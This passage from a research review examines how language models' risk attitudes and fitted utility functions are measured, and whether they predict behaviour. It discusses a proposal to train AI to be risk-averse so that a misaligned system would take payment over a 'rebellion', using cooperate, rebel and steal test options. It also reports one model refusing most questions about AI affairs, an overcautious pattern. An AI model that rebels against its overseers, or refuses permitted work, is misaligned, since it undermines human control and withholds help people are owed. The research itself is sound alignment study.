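Newer models were generally more consistent across repeats and formats, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. The exceptions were among the mini and nano models. Newer full-size models were also closer to risk neutral. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. An expected-value maximiser that takes the sure amount in a tie would also score 9.49 on this list.

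The smaller models changed less steadily across versions. GPT-4.1 mini was at 10.02 tokens and GPT-5.4 nano at 7.06, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of neutrality.

### Raising the stakes

To test the effect of stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles that pay either half or one and a half times their expected value. At the lowest stakes the prizes are $5 and $15, and at the highest they are $5 million and $15 million. The study subtracts the expected value from the certainty equivalent, so its premiums are negative for risk-averse models. The table reverses the sign:

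| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Relative risk aversion at $10 | Relative risk aversion at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutrality at all stakes.

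Relative risk aversion is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient multiplied by the amount of money, r = −x·u″(x)/u′(x). The values in the table assume that only the payoffs in the question count, and that r is constant within each gamble. For small risks, the risk premium as a share of expected value is roughly ½rs², where s is the standard deviation divided by the expected value. Here s is 0.5, so the share is about r/8, and a 5% premium gives r ≈ 0.4.

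The approximation is less accurate for a 15% premium, but we can check the result with u = ln x, for which r = 1 everywhere. Under this function, an even chance of $5 million or $15 million is worth √(5 × 15) = $8.66 million, a premium of 13.4% of the $10 million expected value. A 15% premium therefore requires r slightly above 1.

The rise in r from 0.4 at $10 to 1.1 at $10 million is consistent with a single utility function, since one function can have an r that increases with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues note that people also became more risk-averse at higher stakes in experiments with real payoffs.

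The design could hardly have produced a contradiction, though. If the stakes rise tenfold from one gamble to the next, the prize ranges don't overlap, and some increasing utility function will fit any certainty equivalents that lie between each gamble's prizes. Testing for consistency requires gambles with overlapping prize ranges.

Another experiment in the study used such gambles, stated in dollars with no story and with expected values from $4 to $200. Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $0 or $400 at $123, a premium of 38%. When the low prize was zero, Qwen3-8B took even the smallest sure amount on the list. These are the two models that looked risk-neutral at every level in the experiment on stakes. In that experiment, the gambles never paid less than half their expected value, and the prompt stated that value and asked for an explanation. Either difference may explain the change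 in results. Llama's apparent indifference to stakes was therefore observed only with one kind of gamble and one prompt.

### Small gambles and Rabin's argument

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that aversion to small gambles has absurd consequences if utility depends on total wealth. Opus 5's 5% premium at the lowest stakes illustrates why. It means that the model finds a sure $9.50 as good as an even chance of $5 or $15. Compared with taking the $9.50, the gamble is an even chance of losing $4.50 or gaining $5.50.

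Suppose an agent with an increasing, concave utility function turns down this gamble at every level of wealth w. Then

u(w + 5.5) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 4.5).

Because the function is concave, the left side is at least 5.5u′(w + 5.5) and the right side is at most 4.5u′(w − 4.5). It follows that

u′(w + 5.5) ≤ (9/11)u′(w − 4.5).

Every additional $10 of wealth reduces the value of a further dollar to the agent by at least 18%. Once the agent is $100 richer, a dollar is worth at most 13% of what it was worth before.

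If a dollar is worth m at the agent's present wealth, even an unlimited gain is worth at most 10m(1 + 9/11 + (9/11)² + …) = 55m. A loss of $40 costs at least 10m(1 + 11/9 + (11/9)² + (11/9)³), or about 55.4m. The agent would therefore refuse a coin toss that might lose it $40, however much it could win.

Opus 5 doesn't behave like this. Its certainty equivalent for the largest gamble is about $8.5 million, so it turns down a sure $8 million for an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Either its caution about $5 and $15 would disappear at other levels of wealth, or its utility function doesn't apply to total wealth. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the prompt doesn't specify wealth. If the function covers only the payoffs in one question, a relative risk aversion of 0.4 explains the answer without absurd consequences.

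That solution doesn't work as well when a gamble's two possible amounts are large and close together. In the experiment with bare gambles, GLM-5.2 valued an even chance of $170 or $230 at about $182, and an even chance of $0 or $400 at about $65. A power function fitted to the second answer gives the first gamble a value of $199. A single function could fit both answers if it bent sharply near $182. But GLM-5.2 also valued an even chance of $3.40 or $4.60 at $3.80, so the function would need another bend near $3.80, and probably at many other amounts.

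GLM-5.2's answers look more like the crude rule that values a 50-50 lottery at the lower prize plus a fixed share of the gap between the prizes. When the expected value was $200, its share was 19% for the narrow gamble and 16% for the wide one, while Kimi K3's shares were 35% and 34%. An agent that follows such a rule fails the crossed-gamble check, so a fractile chain for either model would probably fail it too. The rule doesn't fit GLM-5.2 perfectly, because its share was about a third when the expected value was $4.

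### Choosing for someone else

Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to make the 20-token choice for themselves, for a human and for another AI. Five of the nine distinguished between recipients:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
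| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when a human received the tokens. This is consistent with the instructions, which told the model to estimate what the recipient would prefer. A model that predicts people are risk-averse should accept a smaller sure amount on their behalf, even if its own utility function is linear. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 whoever received the tokens.

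Llama's three estimates all lie between 9.5 and 10.5, the range an expected-value maximiser can score depending on how it breaks ties. Llama may therefore value tokens the same way whoever receives them, and its estimates may shift only because it breaks the tie at 10 differently.

Another version of the prompt linked the tokens to a consequence. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant more GPU cores or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, and for a human, each token was worth $10. Of 42 valid comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Most shifts were smaller than one token. Opus 5 had the largest, switching 1.06 tokens earlier when the tokens determined its own steering and 1.18 tokens earlier when they determined another AI's. Gemini responded only to money for a human, with a shift of 0.67 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any consequence.

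These shifts are compatible with a single utility function if its outcomes include the number of tokens, what they buy and for whom. But experimenters could explain away any inconsistency by redefining the outcome, so they have to decide which details belong to it before they see the results. A GPU core could plausibly be included, but not the position of an option in the prompt.

In realistic stories, the model may not want more of what is being offered. One vignette offered an AI a choice between the right to make a fixed number of decisions per 100 without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. In one answer, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averaged 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. It would be a mistake to read this answer as extreme risk aversion, because that reading depends on the method's assumption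 that more is better.

Opus 5.5's refusals also depended on the recipient. It refused most often when choosing for itself, less often for a human (69% of the time), and least often for another AI. In the realistic vignettes, it refused 70% of the questions about AI and 33% of those about human affairs. The size and spread of the gamble didn't explain the pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 was reacting to the wording rather than to the decision, partly because its refusals depended strongly on the order of the options. Since so many answers are missing, the experiment can't show whether the recipient changes Opus 5.5's attitude to risk.

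### Do newer models simply calculate the expected value?

Models have become steadier and more risk-neutral at the same time. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that both changes occurred because newer models more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. A correct calculation gives the same result however the question is worded.

Their evidence includes the format comparison. Early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt listed all the sure amounts together, and when it included an instruction to reason before answering. Both conditions make calculation easier. However, the list runs from 5 to 15 tokens, so its midpoint is the lottery's expected value, 10 tokens. A model that always switches in the middle of a list will look risk-neutral without calculating anything. This problem doesn't affect the result for prompted reasoning.

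The researchers also examined answers in which models chose the option with the lower expected value. They compared older and newer models from seven families and had two other AI models classify 13,538 such answers. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the stated value was rarely wrong. Older models' answers mostly identified the option with the higher expected value but gave more weight to the story.

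Newer models pay less attention to the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose in all seven families, from 35% to 93% in the GPT family. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models have learned to act on expected value more than to calculate it. They caution that a model's written explanation may not reveal how it made its choice.

A model's answers can also change little with wording when the model is not risk-neutral. The researchers compared vignettes in which a low outcome was only a smaller number with vignettes in which it crossed a threshold and triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Risk aversion was about equally strong in both, but rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 15–24% of the list's range in three vignettes without a threshold and by only 1–6% in three with one.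 The researchers tentatively suggest that a model gives steady answers whenever only one rule fits the situation, whether that rule is to maximise expected value or never to cross the threshold.

A utility function that jumps at the threshold can represent the second rule, but the fractile method assumes the function has no jumps. If everything below the threshold has utility 0 and everything above it has utility 1, no sure amount has utility 1/2. A price list would still produce a switch point at the threshold, and the experimenter would wrongly assign that amount a utility of 1/2.

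### Is a calculated straight line a preference?

If a model always chooses the option with the higher expected value, a linear utility function fits its choices perfectly, but it is less clear whether that function reflects a preference.

A model that chooses by calculating expected value arguably still has a utility function, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is only about an agent's choices, not how it makes them. The calculation alone doesn't determine the choice either. In nearly all the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 chose the option with the lower expected value, it had first worked out the expected values. A model that consistently acts on the result has a disposition that Sonnet 4 lacked, and that disposition predicts its other choices.

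The opposing view is that the model solves a problem about numbers without considering what they stand for. Newer models apply much the same rule to tokens, teraflops and tonnes of grain, although the value of each need not rise in proportion to its amount. The best choice can then depend on which number the prompt states.

In Mikaelson and colleagues' pension vignette, a fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal chances. The average is 7%, so a model that maximises the average stated return should prefer a sure 7.5%. But a dollar in the fund grows to $3.11 or $1.22, which averages $2.16. A sure return would have to be 8.0% to match that, so a model that maximises expected final wealth should choose the fund over a sure 7.5%. The researchers found 82 answers that used compounded wealth or another specialised quantity instead of the plain average, 74 of them in this vignette.

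An experimenter could describe the same funds by annual return in one prompt and by final balance in another. A model with a preference over outcomes would make the same choice both times, while a model that averages the numbers in the prompt would switch. Rewording the token gambles can't test this, because the prompts describe every outcome only as a number of tokens.

The results on stakes suggest that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted about 8% less than the expected value of the $10 million gamble, even though the prompt stated that value. It behaved differently at $10, so the size of the payoff must have influenced its choice.

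### Bids in the St. Petersburg game

Huang and colleagues found a similar mixture of caution and calculation in the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. But an agent with a concave utility function can value the game modestly. With u = √x, it would value the game the same as a certain $5.83.

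When asked for the most they would pay, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite answer at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if none landed heads, which makes the expected value exactly $21. At the same temperature, 26 models fell into the category for bids of $21, which also included any infinite or impossible bids.

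No increasing utility function can explain this change. The two games pay the same if heads appears within 20 tosses, and otherwise the original pays at least twice as much, so the original first-order dominates the limited version. For the square-root agent, the limit reduces the value of the game by about a cent. Yet at least half the models with finite bids had offered $10 or less for the original, so at least eleven of the 28 must have offered more for the limited version than for the original.

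A model that calculates the expected value only when it is finite would produce this pattern. When a prompt asked the models to work out the expected value of the original game before bidding, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids. Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't calculate the expected value of the game, so their sample probably overstates how common such calculation is. The bids are also stated prices, which may differ from what the same models would choose.

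The study also varied the player's wealth, which is relevant because of Rabin's argument. An agent with logarithmic utility over total wealth should bid somewhat more with $10,000 than with $100. Only 5 of the 28 models raised their bids moderately in this way. Ten barely changed their bids, and 13 were classed as bidding everything they had. So a utility function over wealth would not describe how most of these models bid.

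### Consistent rankings and averages

A model may remain more cautious than other models even if its answers vary. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on three tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and dividing money among three assets. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how to act. The researchers estimated how risky its actions were at each level of reported danger and averaged these estimates into one score.

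Sun and colleagues report that five of the six models had the same order of caution on all three tasks. They excluded the sixth, Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Excluding a model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the rankings were random, the probability that removing one of the six models would leave the other five in perfect agreement would be at most 1 in 2,400.

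However, the score isn't a utility function. The tasks have no stated probabilities, and the score depends on how each model uses the danger scale. If two models always act alike but one rates every situation 20 points lower, that one will look more cautious because it takes the same precautions at a lower reported danger. The ranking could be consistent just because each model uses the scale consistently. In the drone task, the model also gave its rating after the flight, so its actions may have influenced the rating.

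Mikaelson and colleagues averaged certainty equivalents over 21 settings and found that the direction of a model's risk attitude was more stable than its strength. No model was reliably risk-averse in most settings and reliably risk-seeking in another. This result is more informative for Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were clearly risk-averse in most settings, than for models that stayed close to neutral throughout.

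An average can hide large differences between prompts. A model could have a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens under half the wordings and 11 under the other half. Its average would be 9.5, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it would take a sure 9 tokens under the first wordings and refuse a sure 10 under the others. The average could help a developer compare this model with others over many prompts, but to predict its answer to a particular prompt, the developer needs the certainty equivalent for that wording.

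## Whether measured utilities predict what agents do

Some fitted utility functions predict held-out lottery choices well, but those choices are the same kind of question used to fit the functions, usually with a one-letter answer. Someone who deploys an agent wants to predict what it does when it isn't being asked to choose between lotteries, such as how carefully it works or whether it takes a risky shortcut.

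No published study seems to have fitted a utility function to a model's lottery choices and then used it to predict how the model handles a real task with tools. The closest studies start from choices between sure outcomes, from stated interests, or from risk aversion that the researchers trained into the model.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests predictions on choices closer to the original questions. It fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the final round of games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions cover the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. They were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff, which is the quantity a utility function for money is supposed to describe.

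In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decisions, then infer the utility function that best explains those decisions. They report that preferences inferred this way describe the model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. A utility function inferred from decisions under uncertainty may therefore predict actions better than a ranking of sure outcomes does.

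### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between pairs of sure outcomes. In three domains the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and in the fourth they were political policies. They then fitted a utility scale for each model and domain, using the noise-based method of Mazeika and colleagues. The 28 scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the least accurate predicted 88.9%.

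None of these choices involved a lottery, so the scales don't measure attitudes to risk. The sizes of the utility gaps are also hard to interpret. The models answered at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no randomness, so the gaps mostly reflect order effects and choices that don't fit the ranking. Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve. In the religion domain, where accuracy was highest, always picking the outcome that saved more people would have worked well, because every model's top three outcomes saved 1,000 people and its bottom three saved one.

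The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the outcomes, read each pair in both orders and judged which text was better.

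Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt. The win rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes.

| First text | Second text | Wins for the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
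| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the effort instruction clearly helped in 25. Incident reports grew by about 66 words with the effort instruction and by less than two with a preferred outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result for preferred outcomes. A small effect of preferred outcomes is still possible, but the interval excludes one close to the size of the instruction's effect.

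### Would a utility maximiser have tried harder?

The comparison between preferred and dispreferred outcomes is weaker evidence than it first appears. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by d and has a cost c in utility. The effort is worthwhile if

d × [u(outcome) − u(no funding)] > c.

If effort doesn't reduce the model's utility, the model should do its best for any outcome that is better than no funding. Saving one jellyfish is presumably better than no funding, even if it ranks near the bottom of the list, so a utility maximiser would write equally well for a jellyfish and for 60 humans. The fitted scales have an arbitrary zero, so they don't show which outcomes are better than no funding.

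Other results in the study make this explanation unlikely. The effort instruction improved texts even though both prompts offered help for a children's hospital, so the models weren't already doing their best for a good cause. Zhou and Ackerman also compared preferred outcomes with a competition that offered no outcome. An agent with no aversion to effort should write better when it has something to gain, but higher-utility outcomes didn't reliably improve the texts.

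However, models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research, even after the researchers had removed refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes independently of the models' rankings, so we don't know where they would fall on the utility scales. The models may write worse texts only for outcomes they rank extremely low, or the wording may trigger caution from safety training without the models weighing outcomes at all. Including the harmful outcomes in the preference questions could start to separate these explanations.

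The main experiment shows a faint hint of the same effect. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman later explained that this came entirely from the policy domain and seemed to reflect worse writing for disliked policies. Across all comparisons, though, larger utility gaps did not reliably lead to more wins for the preferred side.

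### Hypothetical payoffs and other objections

The sponsor did not exist, and a reader objected in an online discussion of the study that the models could probably tell. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. He added that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion and more often took the scenario at face value, according to two other models that reviewed it.

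This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the models ignored the outcomes altogether. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they doubted the rewards, because a model might avoid helping a harmful project even if it thinks the project is probably fictional. Replacing a fictional donation with a real one may not help, because the prompt would contain the same words and the model would have no new reason to believe them. A better test would let the model check a record of earlier donations.

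The objection also applies to lottery questions, where nobody pays the winnings. Hypothetical consequences can still affect these answers, since telling models what their tokens would buy changed some certainty equivalents. But an invented reward that affects a choice may not affect the quality of an essay.

Other readers asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. Ackerman noted that the effort instruction easily beat the baseline, while preferred outcomes did not improve on it. Readers also asked whether training for quality had broken the link between preferences and performance. He agreed that testing models without this later training would be interesting, but saw no reason to expect them to act on their preferences more readily.

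Another reader pointed to a study in which models' reported motivation matched their choices. Ackerman replied that such studies compare different tasks, and that a model's report of liking a task may partly predict how well the model will perform on it. His own experiment kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, studied a wider range of behaviour. They asked five unnamed frontier models which recipient they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly. These direct rankings correlated with the rankings from the pairwise choices at 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order.

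The researchers then tested whether these preferences predicted behaviour in separate sessions:

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94–0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80–0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five |
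| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear relation in two |
| Completing tool-based tasks to win money for a recipient | No significant relation in any model |

The refusals are better evidence of an effect on behaviour than the close match for advice, since nobody asked the models to refuse more often for recipients they liked less. For advice, the question "which should I support?" is similar to "which do you prefer?", and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

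On the reading questions, one model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. The tool-based tasks had too few attempts to reveal an effect that small. Each model attempted 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients, for a total of 1,325 general attempts and 400 cybersecurity attempts per group. If a model succeeded on about half its attempts, the difference between groups would have to be roughly 5 percentage points on the general tasks and 10 on the cybersecurity tasks to be detected reliably.

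Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs a correct answer, and the preferences could then reappear in less clear-cut situations. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which are stable but don't function as goals. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results are weak evidence about whether models deliberately pursue a preference.

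### Rooms with prices and rewards

Preferences may have more influence when a model's action determines what it gets. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested this with three Claude models in a text-based environment with four rooms. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, then filled one room with letters on those topics. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move around, read letters or wait.

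In one condition, once the model had read four letters, entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. The model had 200 coins. In another condition, entering the preferred room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. There were ten sessions per model and condition. The table shows the share of letters that each model read in its preferred room:

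| Model | No coins | Preferred room costs most | Preferred room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 read about as much in every room. With coins, Opus 4 still read most in its preferred room. Sonnet 4 read more letters of criticism than letters on its preferred topics (4.6 per session compared with 2.5), and the gap was wider for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 kept entering and leaving the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

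Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a share of 25% suggests a strong preference when the alternative is ten times cheaper. That would follow if the coins were worth something to the model, but the researchers gave them no purpose and did not say how many coins counted as a lot. The fee was also a weak deterrent because it applied to entering a room rather than reading a letter, so a model could pay 20 coins once and read all 20 letters in its preferred room.

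For the same reasons, we can't infer from the experiment how many coins a letter was worth to a model. The researchers acknowledge the problem with entry fees, but argue that all three models should have behaved alike if only coins had mattered. The differences between models do suggest that something else mattered, but they may also reflect ability, since Opus 4 often misjudged its balance and Sonnet 4 got stuck in loops.

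### Trained risk aversion in new situations

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, come closest to the question about lotteries. They trained models towards a known utility function and tested how far the resulting caution carried over. Their target was constant absolute risk aversion, with

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x),

where x is in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, however rich it already is.

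The function never rises above zero, so even an unlimited gain adds at most 1 to the agent's present utility of −1. A loss of about $69 subtracts as much. The agent would therefore refuse a coin toss that might lose it $70, however much it could win. The training aims for this kind of behaviour, which Rabin considered absurd in people. It builds on a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill to make AI systems risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would accept a small payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

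For example, suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing an agent enormous wealth, and the agent would lose nothing if it failed. An agent with this utility function would prefer any sure payment above about $69. If the rebellion had a 90% chance of success, that threshold would rise to about $230. For a risk-neutral agent that could win $1 billion, the thresholds would be $500 million in the first case and $900 million in the second.

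The test questions contain three kinds of option, named after this proposal. "Cooperate" offers a fairly high chance of a moderate payoff and is the right choice under the target utility function. "Rebel" offers a lower chance of a much larger payoff, and a risk-neutral agent would take it. "Steal" offers a higher chance of a smaller payoff, so it attracts overly cautious agents.

Dhoot and colleagues print one question in full. The cooperative option has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, for an expected value of $14,280. The rebellious option has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000, for an expected value of $678,800. Under the target function, the loss has a utility of −e⁷⁰⁰, which is so negative that only its probability matters, so the cooperative option ranks higher.

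An agent that simply minimised its chance of a loss would give the same answer, so success on such questions shows that a model has become cautious, but not that it has learned this utility function. Gambles close to the agent's point of indifference are a better test of whether it has learned the function.

The researchers wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. They put a description in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to imitate the first copy on open-ended decisions without seeing the description. The training included no menus of two options with numerical probabilities. For comparison, they trained other copies directly on low-stakes questions in the test format.

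Character training worked much better for the two Gemma models than for the two Qwen models. The Gemma models' caution extended to higher stakes and GPU hours, and more weakly to lives saved and money for a user. The description mentioned only resources under the model's own control, so the weaker effects aren't necessarily failures.

The researchers also tested four other versions of the task: the decision was part of a larger piece of work, the model had to act through a tool call, words such as "likely" replaced the numbers, or the model divided a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. On these versions, the best character-trained copies of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for copies trained on the test format. Picking the best of twelve copies overstates the method's performance if the same results were used to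 pick it. With Gemma, copies trained on the test format did as well as the character-trained copies or better.

When there was no menu, models trained on the test format often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble. They had learned to give cautious answers to only one kind of question. Character training avoided this problem, but the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the point of indifference. It had become cautious in general but had not learned the degree of risk aversion that the utility function specifies.

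### Two readings of the gap

When a model's choices don't predict its actions, the fitted utility function may describe only how the model answers questions, or it may describe a real preference that the model had no way to act on in that task.

The models trained on the test format support the first reading, since their caution often disappeared when the menu was removed. The writing experiment also supports it, because the models wrote better texts when told to, so any preference could have affected their writing. The second reading can still explain that result if training has taught models to make an effort when asked and to ignore what they might gain from it. But a preference that training has blocked so thoroughly is of little use for predicting the model's work, at least until the training changes.

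The second reading is more plausible for the tool-based tasks in Slama and colleagues' study. A model already solving a problem as well as it can has no obvious way to do better for a recipient it ranks highly. It could do worse for one it ranks low, but helpfulness training discourages that, and the experiment was too small to detect a slight drop in performance.

Preferences predicted behaviour better when the models were selecting something, such as a recipient to recommend or a room to enter, than when they had to work harder for a reward. A utility function for lotteries likewise predicts which risky plan an agent will choose, not how well it will carry out the plan. The models did not write better essays for outcomes they preferred, but this is not direct evidence against such a function.

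A direct test would present the same gamble as a lottery question and as a job. Suppose a model's choices between lotteries over numbers of processed files fit u = √x. The experimenter could give it a folder and two scripts, a slow one that reliably processes 36 files before the deadline and a fast one that processes all 100 half the time and otherwise none. The function predicts that the model will run the slow script. The instructions would have to leave the choice open, and the model would have to learn the success rates from a log instead of a list of stated odds. If it regularly ran the fast script even though it could state the odds correctly, the utility function fitted to its lottery choices would not predict its behavior on the job.
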